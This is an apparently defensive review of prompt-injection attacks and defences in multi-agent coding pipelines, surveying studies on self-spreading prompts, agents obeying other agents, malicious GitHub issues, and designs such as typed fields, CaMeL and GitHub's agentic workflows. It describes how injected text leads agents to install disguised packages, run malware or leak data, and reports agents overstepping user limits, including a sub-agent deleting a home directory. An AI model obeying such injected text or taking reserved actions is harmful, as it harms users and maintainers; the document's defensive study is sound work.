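Models also change faster than the pipelines around them. Few of the models in Nakibly and Babo's test followed hidden instructions, so a newer model might well not follow the instructions in the title that worked on Claude Opus 4.5. But the shared cache and the over-privileged nightly token would be just as dangerous if an attacker found another way to run code in the triage workflow.

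Attackers who want to avoid attention may leave little evidence to report. Khan noticed the failures in Cline's nightly workflow because its logs were public and he kept checking them after Cline ignored his report. If the intruder's files had worked, the workflow might not have failed.

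## Experiments on how models treat messages from other agents

In an experiment, researchers can repeat an attack and change one thing at a time. This lets them test whether the coding agent trusts a stranger's request more when the triage agent passes it on, and whether arranging the agents differently changes the damage.

### Prompt Infection and agent-in-the-middle

*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) describes an attack in which a prompt copies itself from agent to agent. The attacker only needs to get the prompt into something that one agent will read. That agent repeats the prompt in its output, where the next agent reads it. The prompts spread even when the agents didn't share all their messages.

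*Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He et al., 2025) instead puts the attacker between the agents. Its agent-in-the-middle intercepts and manipulates the messages addressed to one agent, without compromising any agent directly. The paper models a system as agents, the links between them and their messages, without tools or databases, so the study concerns what an attacker could do by controlling a link. Signatures would expose this tampering unless the attacker had a signing key, whereas an infected prompt would pass a signature check.

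A later paper, *AgentWorm* (2026), measured how far such prompts travel. Its prompt is designed to be saved in AGENTS.md, the file of standing instructions that OpenAI's labelling agent loaded. Across five models, an average of 23% of trials failed at that stage. One version relied on agents copying the instruction directly, and it gradually lost its meaning. It passed from one agent to the next 74% of the time and travelled an average of 3.0 hops out of a possible five. If that rate applied to both handoffs in the example pipeline, the text would reach the release agent about 55% of the time (0.74²).

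In *CARI* (2026), five coding agents ran one after another and shared no conversation history, only a file that the previous agent had created. All five followed the instruction in the file, sent an IP address to a test server and wrote a new file containing the instruction for the next agent. This shows that a shared file is enough to carry an attack, but the experiment wasn't designed to estimate how often a handoff would fail.

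### The Dark Side of LLMs

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tested most directly whether models obey other agents. They gave 18 models a command that would unpack and run malware, and delivered it in three ways. In the third, one agent read a poisoned document and asked a second agent, which had access to a terminal, to run the command. The current version of the paper gives these results:

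| Source of the command | Models that ran it at least once, of 18 |
|---|---|
| A user's prompt | 17 (94.4%) |
| A document the agent retrieved | 15 (83.3%) |
| Another agent | 18 (100%) |

Llama 4 refused the command whether it came from the user or the document. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 refused it only when it came from the document. All three models ran it when it came from another agent. Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy and apply weaker safety rules to them.

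The comparison doesn't establish that models place special trust in other agents, because the wording changed along with the sender. The user and document versions surrounded the command with crude pressure, such as an order to ignore everything the model knew. The second agent received the bare command, which had fewer signs of manipulation, and its only role was to execute the calling agent's instructions. A model could have run the command because it looked less suspicious or because running commands was its job.

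The scoring also pushes every figure towards 100%. Lupinacci and colleagues tried six prompts up to three times each and counted a model as vulnerable if any attempt succeeded. If each attempt independently had a 5% chance of success, a model would have about a 60% chance of being counted as vulnerable after 18 attempts. Their results for single prompts are more informative. The best prompt sent through another agent succeeded on every model, while the best prompt for the document attack had a success rate of 77.8%.

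A smaller test produced the opposite ranking. The researchers replaced the terminal with a tool meant only for ping, a program that checks whether another computer responds, and tried GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All three models added the harmful command after the address when the malicious text came from a user or a document. None did when it came through another agent, because the second agent kept only the address. The attack worked again when the tool was a file-search program with an option to run commands.

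OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since replaced all nine of their models in the study. By autumn 2026, researchers were testing GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The 100% figure applies to mid-2025 models with minimal security instructions and can't be assumed to hold for current models.

### Whether the sender makes a difference

In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) gave models a false report with identical wording, either as the result of a sub-agent's work or as a message from a peer. Models adopted the report's claim in 102 of 120 cases (85%) when it came as a sub-agent's result, and in 18 of 39 (46%) when it came as a peer's message. Another agent supplied the report both times, so that can't explain the gap. Models may be more likely to accept a sub-agent's result because they delegated the work that produced it.

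One study also counts against the idea that models generally favour other models. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) gave four models questions along with earlier answers attributed to friends, human experts or other language models. The models went along with the experts significantly more often, even when the experts were wrong. The questions had only two possible answers, so the study doesn't show whose request a model would carry out.

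Where text appears can matter more than who wrote it. In *Where You Inject Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) put the same malicious instruction in different files and counted only the runs in which the agent read it. GPT-5.4 followed the instruction 2.6 times as often in a README or TODO file as in a code or data file. For one type of attack, the rate was 86% in a README, 61% in a TODO file and 19% in a code file. For two others, including deleting files, it was zero in every type of file. The pattern varied by model, and instructions were usually most effective at the end of a file.

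A task file tells its reader what to do, so it is closer to a TODO file than to a chat message. On that evidence, the maintainers should worry less about whether the coding agent knows that the triage agent wrote task 17 than about a stranger's words appearing in a field called `request`. Designers can also increase trust deliberately. *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) varied trust between agents across 19 scenarios and found that higher trust improved task success but also led agents to reveal more than they needed to. These results fit the earlier tests of identity cues, in which a "verified" label changed models' behavior in different directions.

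### When a weaker model does the reading

Wang and Mannby's main experiment tested a setup in which a strong model delegates reading to a cheaper one to save money. They wrote 180 facts about a fictional world. For each, they stored a genuine record and added forged records that contradicted it. Each forgery had two signs that it was fake: its date was earlier than that of the record it claimed to correct, and it lacked a reference line that every genuine record had.

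The experiments used Claude Code, with Opus 5 delegating to Haiku 4.5, and Codex, with GPT-5.6 Sol delegating to GPT-5.6 Terra. The table gives the number of facts, out of 180, on which the system adopted the false claim. A dash means the test wasn't run.

| Product and forgery | Strong model reads | Weaker model reads | Strong model delegates to weaker | Strong model delegates to its equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
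| Claude Code, archivist's note | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, five forged documents | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex, archivist's note | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |
| Claude Code, correction notice | 31 | – | 128 | – |
| Codex, correction notice | 172 | – | 180 | – |

In the first three rows, the strong model almost never made the mistake when it read the files itself or delegated to an equally strong model. Delegating to a weaker one caused most of the harm. In the test with five forged documents, Opus noticed the missing reference line every time it read the files itself, but only 96 of the 180 reports Haiku sent to Opus mentioned the problem. The system adopted the false claim in 21 of those 96 cases and in 54 of the other 84. With the archivist's note, however, leaving out the warning didn't predict harm, so the missing warning is only part of the explanation.

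The last two rows weaken the paper's main claim that strong models reading alone made almost no mistakes in more than 1,000 trials. That count covers only forgeries the models were good at catching. Codex's strong model accepted the correction notice 172 times without a sub-agent. When the researchers removed the two giveaways from that notice, both products failed nearly every time, with or without delegation. Having a weaker model read the message therefore matters most when the message contains signs of forgery that a careful reader would notice.

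The products also resisted explicit instructions to automated readers in every test. A false record, which contains a claim instead of an instruction, did succeed. Even that attack didn't work in a code repository, where the model could check a claim with one search. The example project's coding agent can check whether a crash on empty input is real by running the program. It can't as easily check whether "the maintainers have already approved the new library", and it may never see the details that would have made the original issue look suspicious.

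### Roles, topology and memory

Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, asked whether dividing up a task changes how likely agents are to do harm. Their attacker is a malicious user who openly requests a harmful task, so the study tests misuse rather than injected text or a hostile agent. They compared 13 arrangements of agents on browser, code and desktop tasks, mainly with GPT-4o.

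In a star, one agent hands out work to the rest. In a chain, each agent receives the previous one's output. In a mesh, agents message one another with none in charge. The table shows the share of harmful tasks that teams of four specialised agents completed in each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Browser (100 tasks) | Code (160 tasks) | Desktop (44 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10.0% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
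| Star | 31.0% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
| Chain | 16.0% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Mesh | 7.0% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

Teams were usually worse than a single agent, but no arrangement was always the worst. The star did the most harm on browser tasks but the least of any team on the other two kinds of task. The desktop figures come from so few cases that the difference between 4.5% and 9.1% is only two tasks.

Hagag and colleagues think that splitting a task hides its purpose. A specialist told only to click a button has no way to tell that the click completes a fraud, whereas each mesh agent is given the whole goal and can refuse it. In the code chain, work passed from a design agent to a coder, a reviewer and a tester. The system refused only 8.1% of harmful requests at the planning stage, compared with 84.4% for a single agent. The researchers suggest that later agents treated the request as a normal specification.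 That is plausible, though they didn't test it separately, and it should concern anyone who also uses a chain of agents to turn requests into code.

On browser tasks, a lead agent with one general-purpose helper completed 5% of the harmful tasks, half the single agent's rate. With two specialists instead, it completed 38%. Performance on legitimate tasks also improved slightly with the specialists, so measuring only useful work would not have revealed the increase in harmful completions.

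Memory had no consistent effect. When all agents could see the full history, harmful completions on code tasks rose from 17.5% to 23.8% in the star topology and fell from 20.6% to 15.0% in the mesh. The choice of model mattered more. GPT-5.4 completed no harmful code tasks under any arrangement and at most 3% of the browser tasks. Qwen3-VL completed 9% of the browser tasks as a single agent and 40% with two specialists.

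*SoK* (2026), a review of multi-agent security, also concludes that the same architecture can raise or lower risk depending on the model, the protocol and the agents' roles. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026) makes the stronger claim that pipeline structure is the dominant factor, on the grounds that attack success varied about four times as much between types of attack as between models. But measuring the effect of structure requires changing the structure while keeping the attack the same, as Hagag and colleagues did.

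### MasDrift and limits on authority

Agents can also exceed their authority when nobody attacks them. In July 2026, someone asked a Codex agent to clean up one project directory, and a sub-agent deleted most of the user's home directory. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 600 office tasks to study this kind of failure in *MasDrift*. Each task combines work the user wants done with actions the user has reserved. For example, one request is to check vendor payments and prepare a batch, but to issue nothing before the user approves. The agents have the tools for both, and no text in the task encourages them to overstep.

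On average across five models, a single agent carried out a reserved action in 0.4% of tasks, compared with 0.7% for networks of peers and 11.7% for hierarchies, where supervisors pass work down to agents that use the tools. The rate in hierarchies rose from 2.7% with one level of supervision to 19.8% with three. Hierarchies also completed 97.1% of the required work, compared with 86.1% for peer networks. Adding peers to a network barely changed its rate, so the number of agents alone doesn't explain the difference. Deeper hierarchies also had more handoffs and tool calls, and the experiment can't separate those effects.

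Xu and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to handoffs that weaken or omit the user's limit. More than 70% of the losses they found occurred at the first handoff. For example, a maintainer might tell the triage agent that no task may add a dependency without approval, but the task file might mention only the crash.

The paper's own figures suggest that lost or weakened limits explain only some of the violations. In three-level hierarchies, Qwen3.7 Plus carried out reserved actions in 33.5% of tasks, but the limit had been lost or weakened in only 1.3%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 23.0% and 1.0%. A language model judged whether the limit was still intact. In a check against human labels, it missed about one loss in six, far too few to explain these gaps. In most cases, the agent seems to have carried out the reserved action even though its instructions still contained the limit.

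GPT-5.6 Sol showed the opposite pattern. Across the multi-agent arrangements, it lost the limit in 44.7% of runs but rarely took a reserved action. In hierarchies made up entirely of Sol, reserved actions occurred in 1.0% of tasks. The rate rose to 24.9% when Sol led a team of cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano agents, while hierarchies made up entirely of Nano averaged 9.4%. The mixed team was worse than either model working with copies of itself, which doesn't fit Wang and Mannby's rule that a system is as safe as its weakest agent. In their experiment, the stronger model relied on a weaker one that had failed to notice a warning. In *MasDrift*, the stronger model often dropped the limit, and the weaker one then took reserved actions.

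The study's tasks are synthetic and don't include coding, and its peer networks and hierarchies differ from the example's straight chain. The study still gives the maintainers a reason to test the three agents together, because a test of the release agent's model alone wouldn't show what happens when another model writes its instructions.

### Refusal and blocking in IssueTrojanBench

A model can decline to request a harmful action, or software can block the request. In *IssueTrojanBench*, Singh, Yang and Chen (2026) studied both safeguards in coding agents. They turned six ordinary issues from two Python projects into 696 malicious ones. The attacker could influence only an issue or something linked to it, such as a comment, a PDF or a website. The attacker tried to get the agent to take four kinds of action: installing a disguised package, weakening the agent's security settings, creating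 a hidden script, and using up the computer's resources.

The researchers ran every issue on six combinations of agent and model. According to Promptfoo's *Malicious GitHub Issue Injection Against Coding Agents*, 2,776 of the 4,176 runs (66.5%) ended in the unsafe action. Vaughan (2026), in a blog post about *IssueTrojanBench*, gives the breakdown:

| Model | Runs ending in the unsafe action |
|---|---|
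| GPT-5.3 Codex | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.1% |

The kind of action mattered even more. Agents installed the disguised package in 96.6% of runs but used up the computer's resources in only 24.9%. Installing a package is a normal part of fixing a bug, so a model has little reason to stop unless it examines that particular package.

The model explicitly refused in 1,160 of the 1,400 runs that resisted the attack, and treated the source of the text as untrusted in the other 240. The agents' own software didn't block any runs. Vaughan's figures imply that the choice of software made no difference to the average. GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 together averaged 79.2% in Codex Desktop. If the sixth combination was Cursor with Sonnet 4.6, which fits the overall results, the two GPT models also averaged 79.2% in Cursor, and Sonnet scored 41.1% in both Cursor and Claude Code.

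Such software may still be able to block attacks. The agents ran autonomously, so nobody could approve commands. Vaughan argues that the restrictions in Codex's command-line version, which the study didn't test, would have stopped many of the actions, for instance by cutting off the network during an installation. Vaughan inferred this from the product's design rather than by running the benchmark.

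The distinction between a refusal and a block affects how long a protection lasts. A refusal is one model version's response to one piece of text, and it may change when the vendor updates the model or the attacker rewrites the request. A block depends on settings that the maintainers control, but it can also stop legitimate work. *MasDrift* tested two kinds of block. Checking each action against the user's original request changed task completion by at most 4.5 percentage points, while passing permissions down the chain reduced it by up to 36.3 points.

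An attack can also fail without the model refusing it. In the tool-use tests by Guo and colleagues, GPT-5.4 ignored 66.8% of the unsuccessful instructions it read and explicitly rejected the rest. GPT-4o ignored 81.3% and rejected 0.7%. Searching the logs for refusals would therefore miss most of these attempts, and a maintainer has little reason to expect that a model that ignored an instruction once will ignore it again.

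### Why a success rate is not a deployment's risk

GPT-5.4 appears in three of these studies, with very different results.

| Study | Attack | Success against GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | One type of attack, placed in a README | 86% |
| Singh and colleagues | Malicious issues, all four kinds of action | 73.6% |
| Guo and colleagues | Text written by a trained attacker | 33.3% |
| Hagag and colleagues | A user's harmful browser task | At most 3% |
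| Guo and colleagues | Three standard attack templates | 0% |

These numbers are all correct, but they vary so widely that a maintainer could get almost any estimate of "the risk of using GPT-5.4" by choosing one. Much of the variation probably comes from how harmful the requested action looks. A request to install a package resembles ordinary work, while many of Hagag and colleagues' tasks were openly harmful.

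The second and fifth rows also used fixed attacks, which the researchers wrote in advance and didn't adapt to the system they were testing. Fixed attacks can miss weaknesses that adaptive ones find. Guo and colleagues trained a small model to write attacks against GPT-4o, then used it without further training against GPT-5.4 in 30 test cases. It succeeded in a third of them. The three templates failed in every case, even when placed in the same positions, so a test that used only the templates would have found no successful attacks.

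Fixed attacks can also overstate how often attacks succeed. Singh and colleagues' 696 issues came from six originals, and changing the language, capitalization and font size made no difference to the results, so they are much less informative than 696 independent attacks would be. Promptfoo, which tests AI systems for security flaws, notes that the study used a single task prompt and that its success rate doesn't represent the issues that real projects receive. The real attacks that Nakibly and Babo collected from GitHub were far less successful.

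The studies' headline rates also count different things. The 66.5% in *IssueTrojanBench* is a share of runs, and the 100% in *The Dark Side of LLMs* is a share of models that failed at least once. Guo and colleagues leave out runs in which the agent never read the attack. For a real pipeline, those runs matter, as does anything that stops the action afterwards:

P(harm from one attempt) = P(agent reads it) × P(agent acts, given that it reads it) × P(nothing blocks the action, given that the agent acts)

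Most of these experiments estimate only the middle term. The maintainers determine much of the first term by choosing who can write to each channel, and much of the last by choosing what each agent is permitted to do.

An attacker's chance of success also grows with the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 1% per attempt, an attacker who files a hundred issues has a 63% chance. Attempts on the same model aren't fully independent, and maintainers may notice many strange issues. But an attacker can study the agent's public replies and improve the wording each time, which a benchmark with fixed attacks doesn't measure.

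## Which design changes remove a writer and which only filter text

Some defences keep a stranger's text away from an agent, some make the agent less likely to act on it, and others block the resulting action. Sorting them by their effect on W(c), the set of everyone who can write to channel c directly or indirectly, helps show which will still work when an attacker finds better wording.

| Kind of change | Effect on the writer sets | Examples | What an attacker can still do |
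|---|---|---|---|
| Removing writers | Takes someone out of D(c) or cuts a route into W(c) | Narrower folder permissions, separate workspaces, read-only instruction files, some caller checks and approval labels | Use another route or an account that still has access |
| Narrowing messages | Leaves W(c) unchanged but limits what its members can express | Fixed label lists, typed fields, bare issue numbers | Choose a misleading value |
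| Limiting authority | Leaves W(c) unchanged but reduces what the reader can do | Short-lived tokens, gates at the tool, human approval | Misuse the permissions that remain |
| Recognising bad text | None | Warnings in prompts, classifiers, trained refusal | Reword the attack |

### Removing writers

The simplest way to remove a writer is to change a permission. If the coding agent can read the task folder but not write to it, no issue can lead it to rewrite a task. OpenAI's fix for its duplicate-issue workflow partly used the same idea by giving its two agents separate working copies. Such changes work however the attacker phrases the request, and they take little work. A short script can mark tasks as finished in place of the coding agent.

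Caller checks often remove fewer writers than they seem to, because they exclude the public only if the agent reads nothing except the caller's own request. They probably still help, since Wang and colleagues found that workflows were exploitable much less often when they used actions that check callers by default.

GitHub's integrity filter removes writers because it checks who wrote the text, rather than who started the agent. A maintainer can still let a stranger's issue through by adding an approval label, but a refusal label overrides the approval, according to GitHub.

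As documented, the label rule checks only whether the label is present, and anyone with the Triage role can apply labels. If the triage agent in the example pipeline has that role, a stranger could write an issue that persuades it to approve the issue for the coding agent. The rule also doesn't tie the label to a particular version of the text, so the stranger could edit the issue after it is approved. GitHub also offers approval by emoji reaction, which does check the standing of the person reacting. GitHub Next acknowledges that the filter will trust anything posted from a maintainer's stolen account.

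### Narrowing what a writer can say

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, tested typed fields on a bug-fixing agent much like the example's coding agent. They divided the work as follows:

1. A quarantined agent reads the bug report and explores the code. It can pass on only numbers, true-or-false values and choices from fixed lists. Its record gives the kind of bug, the likely size of the fix, and the file and line numbers of suspicious code.
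2. A planning agent that never sees the report uses the record to write three possible plans.
3. A judge model that has seen the report picks a plan but returns only its number.
4. A privileged agent writes the fix from the record and the chosen plan, working on a clean copy of the code.

They ran this design on 180 real bug reports and built simpler versions for a shopping agent that reads product reviews and a scheduling agent that reads emails.

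| Agent | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, typed fields | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, typed fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0.0% |
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0.0% |
| Scheduling | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0.0% |

The zeros follow from the design. The attack on the bug-fixing agent asked it to create an unrelated file, and the record has no field that could hold such a request. The completion rates are more informative. A review score or a time slot fits into a field without much loss, but a bug report often doesn't, and the bug-fixing agent made about a third fewer successful fixes.

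Jacob and colleagues exclude misinformation from their threat model, so a stranger could still get the quarantined agent to point at the wrong lines. The clean copy of the code must also be free of injected text, which the original example pipeline doesn't guarantee because the release agent merges whatever passes the tests.

Restricting the message further, to an issue number, still exposes the coding agent to the stranger's words, even if a maintainer chose the number. The number 412 can't contain an instruction, but the agent reads what the stranger wrote when it opens issue 412.

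*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports the same problem with Randori, an agent that tracks the origin of its data. Randori resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks on a simulated banking assistant. In both failures, the user had told it to read a file and pay as the file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the contents with a different payment request. The software could label the contents as untrusted, but the user's task was to follow them. A stricter version of Randori blocked the attack by refusing to base payments on any file, which also prevented it from doing the legitimate task.

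### Limiting the reader's authority

These defences assume an agent may follow a stranger's instructions, and restrict what it can do next. A gate at the tool checks each action, a short-lived token limits how long a thief can use it, and a human approval step holds the action until a person approves it.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) compared nine defences using an AI attacker that revised its attempts over hundreds of rounds. In more than 20,000 attacks, every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that didn't fail was a filter in ordinary application code that checked each response before the user received it, and nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks. The task suited a filter because the attacker wanted known secrets, which code can search for, but no comparable search will find every harmful change in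 a pull request.

Short-lived tokens would have helped Cline, because the token it failed to revoke would have expired days before someone used it. They would not stop an attacker whose code runs inside the release job while the token is valid.

Human approval takes maintainers' time and works only if they read what they approve. It also has to cover every route to the action, which Cline's approval step did not.

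Limits on what an agent can write don't protect private data if the agent can read too much. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) describes the GitLost attack, in which an agent leaked private data through a comment tool it was allowed to use. Restricting the agent to permitted actions could not have stopped the leak, but removing its access to private repositories would have.

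### Recognising malicious text

Prompt warnings, classifiers and refusal training all leave the stranger in W(c) and depend on software correctly judging the stranger's words. A prompt warning is a direction to the model to ignore instructions in outside content, a classifier scores text and blocks what looks suspicious, and refusal training makes the model itself more resistant.

Attackers who adapt can usually get past such judgements. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks beat every detector it evaluated, even when several were combined. Data Sentinel, one of the defences it tested, uses a hidden test prompt to check whether text contains an injection. Attackers still got the model to do their task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

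Trained refusal has improved a great deal. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) notes that human attacks collected in a public contest now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The paper's own attacker, a group of AI agents that share notes, did much better. The most resistant model tested, Gemini 4 Argon, withstood the attack in 87% of scenarios when the attacker had 150 queries and 66% when it had its full budget. Google DeepMind had switched off the protections outside the model for these tests. The attacker also asked only for harmless, unrelated actions, so a model couldn't detect an attack by the danger of the request. An openly destructive request might succeed less often, but the extra build step in issue 412 looks like ordinary work.

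Training a model against adaptive attacks can also make them more expensive. *SecPO* (2026) raised the average cost of a successful attack from $5.92 to $34.90 this way. That may deter someone attacking thousands of obscure projects, but it is very little to pay for control of a popular package. In one benchmark, the model also completed the user's task in 75 of the 140 attacks that still succeeded. A maintainer who checked only whether the crash was fixed would have missed those 75.

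These defences are worth turning on, because they stop careless attacks without any redesign. But they don't justify taking anyone out of W(c).

### GitHub's agentic workflows

GitHub combines all four kinds of defence in its Agentic Workflows. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) starts from the assumption that an agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't, and will misuse the channels it legitimately has. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes the resulting sequence:

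1. A job checks whether the person who caused the event has a suitable role.
2. Software cleans the event's text, for example by removing links to unapproved sites.
3. The agent runs in a container with read-only permissions and restricted internet access. The integrity filter controls which GitHub items it can see.
4. The agent saves its proposed changes to a file instead of making them.
5. A second agent inspects the file and returns a pass or a fail.
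6. If the file passes, separate jobs make the changes, each with only the permission it needs.

The workflow's author chooses which kinds of change to allow and how many, for example at most three pull requests per run. The separation between steps 4 and 6 limits damage the most. Even an agent that a stranger fully controls has no credential for changing the repository, and a proxy outside the container holds the key for calling the model.

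The cleaning in step 2 is weaker. For example, it converts the angle brackets around a hidden comment into parentheses, but the agent can still read the words. GitHub's diagram labels the result "Safe for AI consumption", which overstates the protection because the cleaning does not remove a request written in plain English.

GitHub's *Threat Detection* describes the inspection in step 5 as an additional layer. The inspecting agent reads text that the stranger has influenced, so it can be misled too. Because it can return only a verdict, a stranger who misleads it gets past one check but gains no new permissions.

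GitHub acknowledges that these stages can't make up for overly broad permissions, as in GitLost. GitHub Next adds that the system tracks data from private repositories but doesn't yet prevent it from leaking. In the documented sequence, the agent's job also saves a cache before the inspection begins. If a later run restores that cache, it becomes a channel that the checks on proposed changes don't cover, and an analyst should add it to the diagram. GitHub's documents explain the design but don't include measurements of how often attacks get through.

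### CaMeL and systems of several agents

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps outsiders' text away from the part of an agent that plans. A privileged model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. To interpret an email or a web page, the program passes the text to a quarantined model, which has no tools. The software that runs the program tracks where each value came from and can block a tool call that would break a security policy. An injected instruction can't add a step to the program, though it may change a summary.

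Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, showed that this protection can fail when agents delegate to one another, even if every agent uses CaMeL. They asked a system of three agents to send a colleague named Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. The attack worked like this:

1. The database agent retrieved the applicants' records, which included an instruction to email the data to an outside address. Its planner never saw the records.
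2. The coordinating agent had its quarantined model summarise them, then placed the summary in a message to the notification agent.
3. The notification agent treated the whole message as its user's request. Its planner read the injected instruction and added an email to its program.

The researchers call this boundary laundering. It would also happen in the original example if the triage agent copied a stranger's words into the `request` field and the coding agent's planner treated the task file as its user's request.

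Their solution, multi-CaMeL, gives each message two parts. One is the instruction, which the receiving planner reads and which can't contain anything derived from a tool's output. The other is outside data, which the planner can refer to by name but can't read. They measured attack success on five models, with 949 attacked tasks for each. The table shows three of the models and the average for all five.

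| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average of all five | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Every attack that succeeded with CaMeL in each agent used boundary laundering. But most of multi-CaMeL's improvement was on older models, and GPT-5.5 resisted these attacks without CaMeL, though Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger, adaptive attacks might still succeed against it. The main argument for multi-CaMeL is therefore how it works, more than the drop from 12.9%.

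On a separate set of industrial tasks, using CaMeL in each agent reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the reductions were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most failures happened because an agent had to commit to a plan before seeing the data. This is a serious drawback for fixing bugs, since the coding agent can hardly plan a fix without knowing what is wrong. Outside data can also still determine which of the planner's prewritten branches runs. The protocol covers agents that call one another directly, and the paper leaves message queues and shared state for future work, so the protocol doesn't yet apply to the task folder.

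Those experiments left CaMeL's security policies turned off. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with and without the policies, using two models. Without policies, it completed 66.7% of tasks with one model and 70.8% with the other. With policies, it completed 37.5% with each. The policies blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but CaMeL resisted 617 of 622 without them. On this benchmark, the policies roughly halved task completion to stop the few remaining attacks, though they might have made a larger difference against an adaptive attacker. Two-thirds of the benchmark's attacks needed a tool call or file read that would never appear in the user's planned program, which made them easy to resist for any system that plans first.

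CaMeL also makes errors in tracking data. Suppose a secret determines whether a program changes a variable. CaMeL marks the variable as secret only if the change happens. If the variable stays the same, its value still reveals something about the secret, but CaMeL doesn't mark it. Multi-CaMeL inherits this flaw.

CaMeL also uses more computing. On 17 desktop tasks in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), it raised input tokens from 1.8 million to 3.0 million and output tokens from about 13,000 to 456,000. The extra model calls cost $5.40 in total, so for a project that handles a few issues a day, the lost tasks would matter more than the added cost.

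### Four defences in a six-agent system

Paul and Nandy presented *Beyond Single-Model Injection* at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. The paper lists 14 attack vectors: three through user input, four through tool outputs, four through messages between agents, and three through manipulation of the orchestrator, the agent that directs the others. They tried all 14 on a six-agent system. Even with protective instructions in the system prompts, 67% of the agents, which must mean four of the six, exceeded their scope at least once. Attacks through tool outputs succeeded 43% of the time.

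They then added four defences, which fall into different groups:

| Defence | Kind of change | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Signed messages with a record of their origin | Removing writers who forge messages | 91% fewer successful injections between agents |
| Cleaning text at every agent boundary | Recognising bad text | 78% fewer successful injections through tool outputs |
| Only the tools each role needs | Limiting authority | No privilege escalation |
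| Watching for unusual messages | Recognising bad text | Detected 84% of cascading attempts |

Together they reduced the overall success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. The 91% is surprising for signatures, because they don't stop an honest agent from passing on an injected request. The record of origin may account for much of it, but *Beyond Single-Model Injection* reports only a combined figure for the two.

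It also reports that adaptive attackers beat single defences more than 85% of the time, but gives no such figure for the four together. Even if a determined attacker still succeeded only 4.2% of the time, 50 independent attempts would have an 88% chance of at least one success. The tool restrictions are the most convincing of the four because they don't require anyone to recognise an attack.

### The example pipeline redesigned

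The maintainers can rebuild the example by combining the stronger parts of these designs:

1. **Triage.** The triage agent reads a new issue in its own job, with read-only access and no secrets. It proposes a task record but can't comment, apply labels or write to the task folder.
2. **Record.** A script checks every field, takes the issue number from GitHub's event data and saves the record. Only this script's account can write to the folder.
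3. **Approval.** A maintainer compares the record with the issue and approves it. The approval contains a content hash of the record, and the coding job's software applies the usual signature and replay checks.
4. **Coding.** In a separate job, the coding agent reads the record and a clean copy of the code. It can't open the issue tracker or browse the internet. A script turns its patch into a pull request with a standard description, and rejects any patch that changes the build script, the dependencies, a workflow or AGENTS.md.
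5. **Merging.** A maintainer reads the change and merges that exact version.
6. **Release.** The release agent drafts release notes for a maintainer to edit, but holds no publishing token. One job builds the package without credentials. Another uploads the finished file with a short-lived token, after checking that a maintainer has approved the file's hash. It never runs code from the repository.

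The record for issue 412 might look like this:

```
task: 17
issue: 412
kind: uncaught-exception
priority: 2
file: 31
lines: 88-94
commit: 9f2c61e
```

`parser.py` is file 31 in that version's numbered list of code files. The free-text `request` field is gone, and so is the `from` line, which anyone could forge.

To see what has changed, the analyst also needs F(c), the set of everyone whose own words can reach channel c. The analyst calculates it the same way as W(c), but follows only arrows that can carry free text.

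| Channel | Direct writers | Public in F(c)? | Public in W(c)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue tracker | The public, two maintainers | Yes | Yes |
| Task folder | The record script | No | Yes |
| Coding agent's pull requests | The patch script | No | Yes |
| Code | Two maintainers | No | No |
| Package registry | The upload job | No | No |

In the original pipeline, the public was in both sets for all five channels. The last two rows now depend on the maintainers, because the calculation doesn't count people as carriers. If a maintainer merges the coding agent's pull requests unread, the public returns to W(c) for the code and the registry. If a maintainer merges outsiders' pull requests unread, the public returns to F(c) as well, and the coding agent may later read a stranger's comment in the source code.

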